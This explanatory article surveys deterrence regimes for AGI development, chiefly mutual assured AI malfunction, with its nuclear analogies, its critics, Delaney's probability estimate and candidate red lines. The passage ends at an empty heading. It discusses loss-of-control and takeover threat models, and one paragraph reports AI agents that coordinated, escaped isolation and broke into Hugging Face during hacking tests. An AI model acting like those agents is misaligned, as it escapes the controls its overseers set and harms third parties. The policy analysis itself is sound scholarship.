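# Deterrence regimes for AGI development

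## Deterrence theory and the AI projects it would apply to

In a deterrence regime for AGI development, states deter one another from seeking dominance through advanced AI by threatening to sabotage or attack the projects that would make it possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive domains, while superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modelled on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) Deterrence theory was developed for armies and missiles, whereas an AI project consists partly of buildings and chips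 and partly of files that its owner can copy. How far the theory applies therefore depends on the details of both the theory and the projects.

### How deterrence works

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, builds on the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's definition of deterrence as "dissuasion by means of threat". A state that deters leaves its rival free to act but tries to convince it that acting would leave it worse off. Compelling a rival is harder because the rival must do something it would rather not do, such as dismantle a facility it has already built. The leading AI projects are already running, which blurs the line between the two. Threatening a state to keep it from starting a new kind of project is deterrence, but threatening it to make it shut down an existing one is compellence.

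Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a parked car, where cameras, an anti-theft device and an empty back seat send the thief to an easier target. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm beyond its failure. A prison sentence for car theft works this way, since it hurts the thief even if he has already sold the car. In military terms, a state that fears an invasion of its ally can use denial by arming the ally so heavily that the attack would stall, or punishment by threatening the invader with economic ruin whatever happens on the battlefield. Wrecking a rival's AI project would be denial, while bombing an unrelated naval base in response to that project would be punishment.

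Some classic theorists hold that denial persuades better than punishment, for reasons Mazarr and colleagues describe. An attacker can count the tanks on the border but has to guess whether the other side intends to retaliate. Punishment also risks further escalation, so the attacker may doubt that the defender will carry it out. In practice, most states use both.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the conditions that any kind of deterrent threat must meet to work. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, and the essay is critical of MAIM.) There must be a red line, the act or threshold that triggers the response, and the rival must have no way to do the unwanted thing without crossing it. The deterrer must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that the deterrer has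 the technical means to carry out the threat (capability) and the resolve to do so despite the consequences for itself (will). The rival must stand to lose more from the threatened response than it would gain by crossing the line. It must also respond to incentives, though it need not be perfectly rational.

MIRI illustrates this with Taiwan. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat includes military intervention and severe economic consequences. This red line is very visible, since nobody can hide an invasion of that size for long. Even so, the United States deliberately keeps its exact response ambiguous, and people still argue about whether it would fight.

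Some evidence on which of these conditions matter most comes from Mazarr and colleagues, who coded 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect other countries from attack, and studied four episodes in depth. They found that the aggressor's motivation mattered most and was sometimes decisive. Weakly motivated states are easy to deter, but a state whose sense of threat verges on paranoia can be impossible to deter. Desperation seems to drive more aggression than opportunism does. Clarity was the second most important factor, and they found no case of failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent. The sample is small, and all the cases concern territory and American guarantees to third countries, so they apply to AI only by analogy. But the finding about motivation suggests that a state may be hard to deter if it believes its survival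 depends on winning an AI race.

The same study stresses that a threat's effect depends on how the target state perceives it, which may differ considerably from what the sender intended. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 despite strong evidence that it would end badly for them. One side's deterrent measures can also look to the other like preparations for attack.

Nuclear deterrence also depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers provide it because an attacker cannot reliably find and destroy them all at once. While both sides have such forces, neither gains anything from a surprise attack. Mazarr and colleagues note that with a survivable second strike roughly in place, deterring a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States did not seem very demanding outside of crises. Any technology that might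 expose the submarines or stop the missiles would therefore threaten deterrence, and this is one of the main reasons strategists worry about advanced AI.

A state uses force pre-emptively when it believes an attack is imminent, for example by destroying bombers that are fuelling for take-off, and preventively when a threat may arise later. An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because it would come before the dangerous system was finished.

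### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project tries to build a model that matches or surpasses the best available at the time. Its most visible ingredient is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for MIRI, points out that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Data centres, the large buildings that house, link and cool these chips, need a steady supply of electricity, about as much as a town uses or more.

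The rest of the project is harder to see from outside. It needs researchers, engineers, and data. It also needs algorithms, the methods for turning data and compute into a capable model, and companies guard some of these as trade secrets. The project produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models cannot be recalled.

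An attack would affect these parts differently. A chip is in one place, and a bomb or a power failure can disable it. Weights are a file, and a developer can keep copies in several places. Knowledge of algorithms is in people's heads and in documents. The owner of a destroyed data centre therefore loses time and money, perhaps a great deal of both, but may keep most of what it has learned.

MIRI concludes that tampering with a training run would at most destroy some progress, because the developers could restart or revert the run even if they noticed the damage late. A run begins with weights set to roughly random values. The chips pass batches of text or other data through the model, compute how far its predictions miss, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, typically over weeks or months. Engineers track the error closely and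 periodically save the current weights as a checkpoint. If a machine fails or the error jumps for no apparent reason, they go back to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

A model's abilities keep growing after pre-training, the long first phase of training. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen tasks, and they then connect it to tools and to software that lets it work through long assignments by itself. MIRI notes that these steps can add a good deal of capability, in ways that developers do not fully foresee. An outsider therefore could not identify a single day on which the dangerous version came into existence.

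Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project that hands this whole process to its own AI systems. They use the term intelligence recursion for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. The older idea of recursive self-improvement involved a single AI rewriting itself, whereas in an intelligence recursion a population of AIs designs the next generation. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace, with 10,000 copies running. On paper, that is the labour of a million researchers. They also consider an overall speedup of only ten, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. This much lower figure leaves room for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. The size of the real speedup is an open question, and it matters because a slow recursion would give rivals months to notice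 and react, while a fast one might not.

In late 2026 AI development has not yet crossed that line. AI systems do a growing part of the work inside the leading laboratories, but people direct it. Governments still have reasons to look ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Two months later, Barnett and Scher, who want development halted, thought that systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Many experts expect a later date, but a defence ministry does not need to be sure of the forecast to start planning.

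The ministry would fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar term, "strategic monopoly", and distinguish it from a lesser dominance in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most contests but is still vulnerable to their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly disabled a country's critical infrastructure would give this lesser dominance. A strategic monopoly would require overturning the nuclear balance, for example by making the oceans transparent so that submarines could no longer hide, by locating every mobile launcher, or by building an effective missile defence.

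All of these are conjectures. Hendrycks and colleagues list them as possibilities without making an engineering case for any, and they note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence in the Cold War without getting an impermeable shield. Barnett and Scher treat turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate problem that a national project would have to solve after building the AI. So having the best model in the world does not by itself make its owner dominant. But a rival has to act on what it fears may happen, and may well do so before it has proof.

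A project can also endanger other countries if its developers lose control, meaning that an AI system acts against their wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the likely result of a recursion run at full speed, and Barnett and Scher consider it the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Both claims are judgements rather than measurements. The risk of losing control gives a rival a second reason to interfere, even if it completely trusts the leader's intentions.

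### Proposals before 2025

The idea of using force to keep a rival from acquiring a decisive weapon dates from the first years of the atomic bomb. Only the United States had atomic bombs until the Soviet test of 1949. During that period and just afterwards, some American officers and officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack them. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the argument through their reports and speeches. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of a survey of the bombing of Japan, reasoned that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first counts as defence. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini called offensive measures the only generally effective defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President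 Truman and bracketed the relevant paragraphs as a political decision for him to make.

The case for preventive war, as TIME's *Background For War* (1950) put it, was that the American lead in atomic weapons would never again be as useful, because once the Soviets had a couple of hundred bombs they could destroy the centres of American industry, however many more the United States built. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be ready to start a war to "compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview shortly afterwards, and the Air Force chief of staff relieved him of command of the Air War College.

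Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile points to uncertainty about what would justify it and to the American ideal of never attacking first. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's reading room, also gives most weight to moral aversion to starting a war, and adds the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was less of an adventurer than Hitler. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union even though it had the greatest lead in a decisive weapon that any state had yet held. This is only one case, and American self-image seems to have mattered as much as any calculation of the odds.

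Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell as another advocate of preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994) more carefully separates the view that the West ought simply to wage war on the Soviets from the view that it ought to do so only if they refused certain terms. He finds that in the early postwar years Russell hoped the United States could use the threat of war, backed by its nuclear monopoly, to press Moscow into accepting world government or international control of atomic energy. This version of Russell's scheme is closer to a deterrence regime for AI than Anderson's is, because it aimed at an agreement and called for war only if Moscow refused.

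Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed something with the same structure for AI in a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower that cap over time, and track every GPU sold, with no exemption for militaries. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, he wrote, the countries inside it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. The scheme assumes, as MIRI's later essay says, that states can monitor some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time. The agreement would come before any airstrike and would bind the countries enforcing it, which would make it harder for the target to describe the strike as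 a grab for advantage.

The next proposal to attract wide attention went in the opposite direction. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. The commission's mandate, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), is to monitor the security implications of trade with China. The first of the report's 32 recommendations, as the news site MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission can only advise Congress, but Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China and little for regulating AI companies.

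Hendrycks and colleagues argue against this recommendation. They describe it in stronger terms than the commission did, as a project to gain a strategic monopoly by building superintelligence in a desert compound, but their objection does not depend much on the stronger wording. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a facility, an attack could disable it, and China would have little reason to wait for the project to succeed or go out of control. In March 2025 they proposed a strategy based on that expected reaction.

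## The mutual assured AI malfunction proposal and its nuclear model

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals would respond to any state's bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. This sabotage, called a maiming attack in the proposal, could range from covert interference with a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability, so neither could gain by starting a nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states are already approaching a similar standoff over AI and that governments should work to stabilise it.

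### The argument step by step

Suppose a rival is close to superintelligence and keeps control of it. It would have machine scientists and engineers better than anyone else's, and could develop new weapons faster than other countries could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the other countries to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. Now suppose that the rival loses control instead. The system would then endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. Either outcome threatens other governments' survival, and promises would not reassure them. Russia, for example, would not relax because Washington promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the essay is their reply to critics of MAIM.)

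The danger comes from the gap in AI capability between countries, not from any absolute level of capability. If two countries could both count on staying a few months apart all the way to superintelligence, neither would have much reason to attack. But an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous difference in capability, so the proposal treats a recursion as a bid for dominance and ordinary AI development as something rivals can tolerate.

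Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easier to disable than to protect. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would divert money and time from its effort to win the AI race.

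States would therefore have both the motive and the means for sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that they will carry it out. Some critics doubt that governments have the foresight to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. This is a good reason to expect espionage and preparation, but it is weaker evidence that a head of government would order a damaging attack on a nuclear-armed country, since cyber commands do not make that decision.

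The last step is that the expectation of sabotage leads to restraint, because a government has little reason to attempt a project it believes rivals will wreck before it can succeed. According to the original paper, this requires no treaty, only a shared recognition of the situation, and would result in a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. But a leading state that did not expect sabotage would race anyway, and its rivals would then have to choose between attacking and backing down.

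### The strategies it rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal with three others. One is a hands-off strategy, with no mandatory testing of AI models, no export controls on chips, and open release of model weights. Its supporters believe AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI helps attackers more in important areas such as biological weapons, where one successful attack can do more damage than defenders can repair. In their view, selling chips and releasing weights without limit would therefore arm terrorists and hostile states.

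Under a voluntary moratorium, countries would stop AI development once systems showed hazardous abilities, such as expert hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. This objection applies to a moratorium that relies on goodwill, but not to Yudkowsky's version, in which the parties would enforce the halt with airstrikes. His version rests on much the same threat as MAIM does.

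Hendrycks and colleagues reject the monopoly strategy, the crash programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, because they expect rivals to attack it. This objection is only as strong as MAIM's premise that rivals would sabotage such a project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, describe what a government that doubted this premise might do. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, harden its projects, and conceal their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep open the possibility of an American victory. Accepting MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, which some Americans would consider a serious drawback.

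Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips at home. They expect the great powers to keep competing in AI, within limits that the threat of sabotage enforces.

### Measures to keep the regime stable

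Hendrycks and colleagues do not think that the standoff would look after itself. They want states to:

- spell out an escalation ladder, so that each side knows how the other might respond and does not mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war
- invest in cyberattacks that can disable an AI project, since a state that has them is less likely to need missiles
- build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
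- keep advanced chips out of the hands of rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats may not deter
- talk to one another about which projects they would find intolerable, and leave data centres that run ordinary consumer services alone
- refrain from fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation
- introduce transparency and verification, eventually including inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone.

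Asking countries to leave their own AI projects exposed has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their national territory against each other's ballistic missiles, except for small defences at specified sites. If one side had been able to shield its cities, the other would have feared losing its deterrent, and might have built many more missiles or considered using them early. Each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. By the same reasoning, a government that started moving its AI project into a bunker would signal to its rivals that their chance to stop it was running out. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, and had the advantage of restricting interceptor sites and radars, which are hard to hide.

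Measures like these make sense only if the standoff exists or is worth creating, and the original paper does not always distinguish between these claims.

### A forecast and a recommendation

The forecast is that MAIM is already the default, because states can spy on and cripple each other's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. The recommendation is that governments should preserve this condition and make it more orderly. The Center for AI Safety is making the recommendation when it tells policymakers to put the strategy "into action". Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was defending. A commenter who defended the paper under their essay conceded that it could have been clearer, and explained that the forecast describes present conditions, with a few large data centres and poor security. The recommendation would matter more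 as those conditions changed. For example, if AI came to need less concentrated computing power, states might choose to keep their chips in a few places anyway, or threaten to attack a rival's underground data centre before it was finished.

One can accept either claim without the other. Someone might expect China to sabotage an American project and still think the United States should do everything it can to prevent this, or might want a mutual standoff but doubt that the two governments will ever create one. The forecast does not describe current behaviour very well. Michael Mazarr, the RAND researcher who led the study of deterrence cases since 1945, finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government seems to be thinking this way so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe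 a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MAIM's defenders can reply that the means of sabotage exist and that fear will follow once AI is more powerful. But this makes MAIM a prediction about how governments will react to something they have not yet seen.

### Delaney's estimate

The most explicit attempt to put a number on that prediction comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, and he breaks the forecast into three premises:

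1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. He gives this about 70%.
2. If so, China will carry out maiming attacks to prevent it. He gives this about 60%, and counts it as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

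The 70% figure is based on the view that China watches American AI closely and will take its implications more seriously as the technology improves. Delaney's counterarguments are that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and that even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise China's nuclear weapons. China can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave the attacker open to retaliation.

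MAIM also depends on AI improving at a moderate speed, and nobody knows whether it will. If AI improved very suddenly, China might notice too late, and if it improved slowly, China might keep up and never face disempowerment. Delaney thinks a takeoff over months to years would be slow enough for China to see and fast enough to frighten it.

He thinks China might attack because it would probably distrust any American promise to respect its sovereignty, but fear of escalation might deter it. China might also expect to catch up by stealing the model weights, which would be much safer than attacking. He thinks the United States might back down because the public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But hawks could win the argument in Washington, or officials could think China was bluffing.

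Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney says he is treating the premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication does not require independence. The probability that three things are all true equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two. Delaney states his premises in this conditional form, so if his figures are also conditional, the product is exact however closely the premises are connected.

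People may not be able to estimate such conditional figures without slipping back into judging each premise by itself. If 70%, 60% and 60% were separate judgements, the chance of all three premises being true could be anything from zero to 60%, depending on how they overlapped. They clearly do overlap, since Delaney himself points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. So if China does attack, it probably has some reason to think the United States will give way, which should raise the third figure. Raising it from 60% to 80% would make the product about 34%.

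Delaney's 25% is better read as the chance that Chinese attacks delay AI development by at least six months and that the United States then backs down. He describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but his second premise already includes a six-month delay, and the first two premises together come to 42%. The 25% also excludes the greatest success for deterrence, in which the United States never races because it expects to be stopped, and China never needs to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, but it isn't counted in the estimate because one of the premises requires actual attacks.

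The estimate is still useful because it shows that someone who finds every step of the argument more likely than not can still think the whole argument probably fails. It does not measure how likely a lasting regime is. Delaney treats as separate questions whether a standoff would survive for years or decades without one side secretly trying to break out, and whether MAIM is desirable. Its desirability depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one feels about a future that the United States shares with China. A considerable risk of war might be acceptable only to someone who thinks AI safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause.

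### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of the criticism of MAIM has concerned its differences from nuclear deterrence.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project is complete |
| Trigger | A nuclear launch | Gradual progress towards a dangerous capability |
| What stays vulnerable | Cities, while retaliatory forces stay protected | The AI projects themselves |
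| Visibility | Sensors can detect missiles in flight | Large data centres are visible, but what the AI can do is mostly hidden |
| Penalty | Loss of the country | Loss of the project |
| Duration | Decades | "Some years", as its proponents hope |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough weapons survive to strike back, and the counterstrike is nearly certain to get through. The weapons do not act on their own, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven (the red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

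Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They call the comparison with MAD "pedagogical" and say that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, although most of these disruptions would be preventive in the usual sense. They say MAIM does not depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can discourage work on a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur.

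MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks that AIs carry out, as the comment defending the paper also points out. Wrecking a rival's data centre does not normally stop the rival from wrecking one in return. Wildeford and Delaney's worry that a country might be unable to strike back after an AI-enabled attack therefore applies to a different kind of conflict.

The answer about attribution is only partly right, because a regime that uses sabotage to communicate still needs some attribution. Sabotage can ruin a training run whoever carries it out, and a saboteur who fears retaliation may well prefer to stay anonymous. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to signal that a state has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack cannot clearly show one country's resolve. If engineers cannot tell sabotage from a software fault, or do not know which of several countries is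 behind it, the targeted state learns only that its systems are unreliable.

A harder problem is that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Mazarr expects a thousand such steps, arriving unevenly in different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion as a usable red line and argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

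Vague threats can deter, but the example given involves an attack that everyone would recognise once it had happened, such as a power cut across a whole country. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains why this matters in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025). She distinguishes deterring a country from *using* a military AI capability from deterring it from *developing* one. She considers development much harder to deter, because the threatening state cannot say clearly what the future system would be like or which signs would show that it was near. She also uses cyber conflict as an analogy, but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. Great powers have had some success in deterring specific cyberattacks in particular contexts, but they have struggled to stop one another from acquiring and using malicious cyber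 capabilities in general. What MAIM tries to do is closer to stopping a capability in general than to deterring a specific attack.

Lonergan accepts that a state may still influence a rival's decisions by credibly threatening its power supplies, data centres and access to chips, even if the state cannot define superintelligence. But she also recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's condition, which threats tend to obscure, that the other side must believe it will be left in peace if it complies. A country that gave up on a recursion would want to know that its ordinary AI work was safe from sabotage. Its rivals cannot give it much assurance while they cannot tell that work from a recursion.

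Intelligence services would find AI advances harder to detect than early nuclear tests. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that the United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test after British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe it until they saw further evidence. A laboratory's AI will release no comparable particles when it begins to improve itself. A state could miss a real advance or, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns, mistake normal activity for a threat and attack unnecessarily.

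Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but deny that it is specific to MAIM. They argue that any race to superintelligence would frighten states that could not see what their rivals were doing, and that MAIM at least gives them escalation ladders, talks and inspections. Mazarr's answer comes from an earlier essay he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that MAIM would commit both sides to threatening war under ambiguous conditions, with each studying the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

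The two sides disagree about what would happen without MAIM. A doctrine that sets out when and how to attack AI projects may prevent some mistakes if frightened states would attack them anyway. But if those states would otherwise have coped without attacking, teaching them to regard a rival's progress as grounds for sabotage could create the danger that the doctrine is supposed to manage. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the forecast, and Delaney's 25% figure, despite its problems, is not reassuring.

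MAIM differs from MAD most in what it leaves vulnerable. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace rested on protected retaliatory forces. Under MAIM, rivals hold hostage the same AI project that they fear, so the project has to stay exposed, and attacking it is worthwhile only until it succeeds. A state watching a rival's recursion could therefore lose its chance to stop it by waiting, whereas a nuclear power with submarines at sea could wait through a crisis and still be able to respond.

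Hendrycks and Khoja say that comparisons with the assumptions of MAD, such as secure second strikes, are generally unhelpful, and that MAD itself survived considerable strain on those assumptions. This does not answer Mazarr's concern that protected forces gave leaders time, which MAIM has to provide in some other way. A maiming attack would leave the victim's nuclear forces intact, so it would not disarm the victim as a successful nuclear first strike would. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also makes the attack more dangerous for the attacker, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

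Mazarr prefers an approach similar to the protected forces of the Cold War. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their AI infrastructure and societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also use the Cold War to argue for more resilient AI projects. MAIM draws on the same history but recommends the opposite. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country hegemony. If he is wrong, resilience could give a rival the well-protected AI project that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

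The reply also doesn't remove the difference in penalties. A government that miscalculates under MAD loses its country, while under MAIM it loses a project that it may be able to rebuild. Rehman and his colleagues observe that giving up the project voluntarily would leave a state about as badly off as having it destroyed, so a determined state has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if the rival races on, because the rival would have to spend resources on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but it gives up much of the claim that the threat alone would keep the rival from trying.

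A superintelligence might turn on the state that builds it, which a nuclear missile cannot do by itself. This difference may work in MAIM's favour, because it gives that state its own reasons to fear the technology. The Modern War Institute notes that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Delaney suggests that if American leaders wanted to slow down under Chinese pressure, they could attribute the decision to their own safety worries, which would be easier to defend at home than giving in to a threat.

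Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement, whereas MAD has had to hold for decades. The shorter duration makes some of MAIM's weaknesses more tolerable, since a fragile regime is more likely to survive five years than fifty, but it also gives both sides less time to learn the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test, and the rivals in an AI race might have to reach a comparable understanding before the first recursion begins.

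## Which AI projects would trigger a response

Under a deterrence regime, states would have to agree on which AI projects rivals may attack and which they have to tolerate. Three of MIRI's conditions for deterrence concern the red line: a state cannot reach the feared outcome without crossing it, rivals can monitor it, and governments can state it clearly.

In the essay, David Abecassis adds time as a fourth need. He objects to MAIM's short "breakout" distance, the gap between something rivals accept, such as AI systems writing software by themselves, and a decisive strategic advantage. After one side crosses the line, its rivals need time to notice, decide and act, and ideally that side can still back down.

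### Five places to draw the line

The candidates range from the last stage of a dangerous project to the factories that make its chips.

| Candidate line | Must a state cross it to reach the feared outcome? | Can rivals detect it? | Can governments state it clearly? | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Probably, with loopholes | Poorly | In words, but hardly in numbers | Disputed: days to years |
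| Dangerous capabilities | Probably | Poorly | Only with an agreed test | Unpredictable |
| Size of a training run | No | Partly | Yes, as a number of operations | Perhaps months |
| Concentration of compute | Only if the limit is low | Fairly well | Yes, as a number of chips | Months to years |
| Advanced chip production | Not if existing chips are enough | Well | Yes | Years |

In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks described the recursion line as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". This line targets the danger directly, but a state may be able to get much of the speed-up from automation while keeping people involved. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised a risk report by the AI company Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If it can, a project that kept a few scientists nominally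 in charge could stay on the permitted side of the line and still pull ahead of its rivals.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks, would cover most projects worth fearing, because AI abilities tend to improve together. For the same reason, it would also cover many ordinary projects. A company that builds a better programming assistant will probably also have built a model that is better at hacking. MIRI points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, so a company could cross the threshold by accident.

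*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work on hacking tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper has 22 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI. A rival that had drawn a red line at advanced cyberattacks could have said that OpenAI had crossed it, even though the break-in was not a bid for world dominance.

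The size of a training run is much easier to state, because it is a count of the arithmetic operations the chips perform. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, and cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute spent on a model and its performance on standard tests. But better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less compute, and post-training adds ability after the big run is over, so a threshold that marks a dangerous run today will be too high in a few years. A compute threshold could also miss a recursion entirely, because the kind that most worries Chan and colleagues needs only better software.

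In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed something close to a limit on how many advanced chips a state may gather in its data centres. Satellites can detect the buildings, and construction takes long enough to give some warning. The limit is hard to set, however. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A limit above what companies already have would therefore permit a recursion, while a lower one would force them to switch off existing data centres. That would be compellence rather than deterrence, and it would disrupt the consumer services that run on the same chips.

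Chip production is the earliest stage at which a state could draw a line. Few companies can make the best AI chips, so there are few factories to watch, and a line here might give years of warning. But it would not affect chips already in use, and it would hold back all uses of AI, not only the dangerous ones. Much of the production is in Taiwan, so a line China drew to restrain the United States, for example, would largely affect a third party.

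### The case for drawing it early

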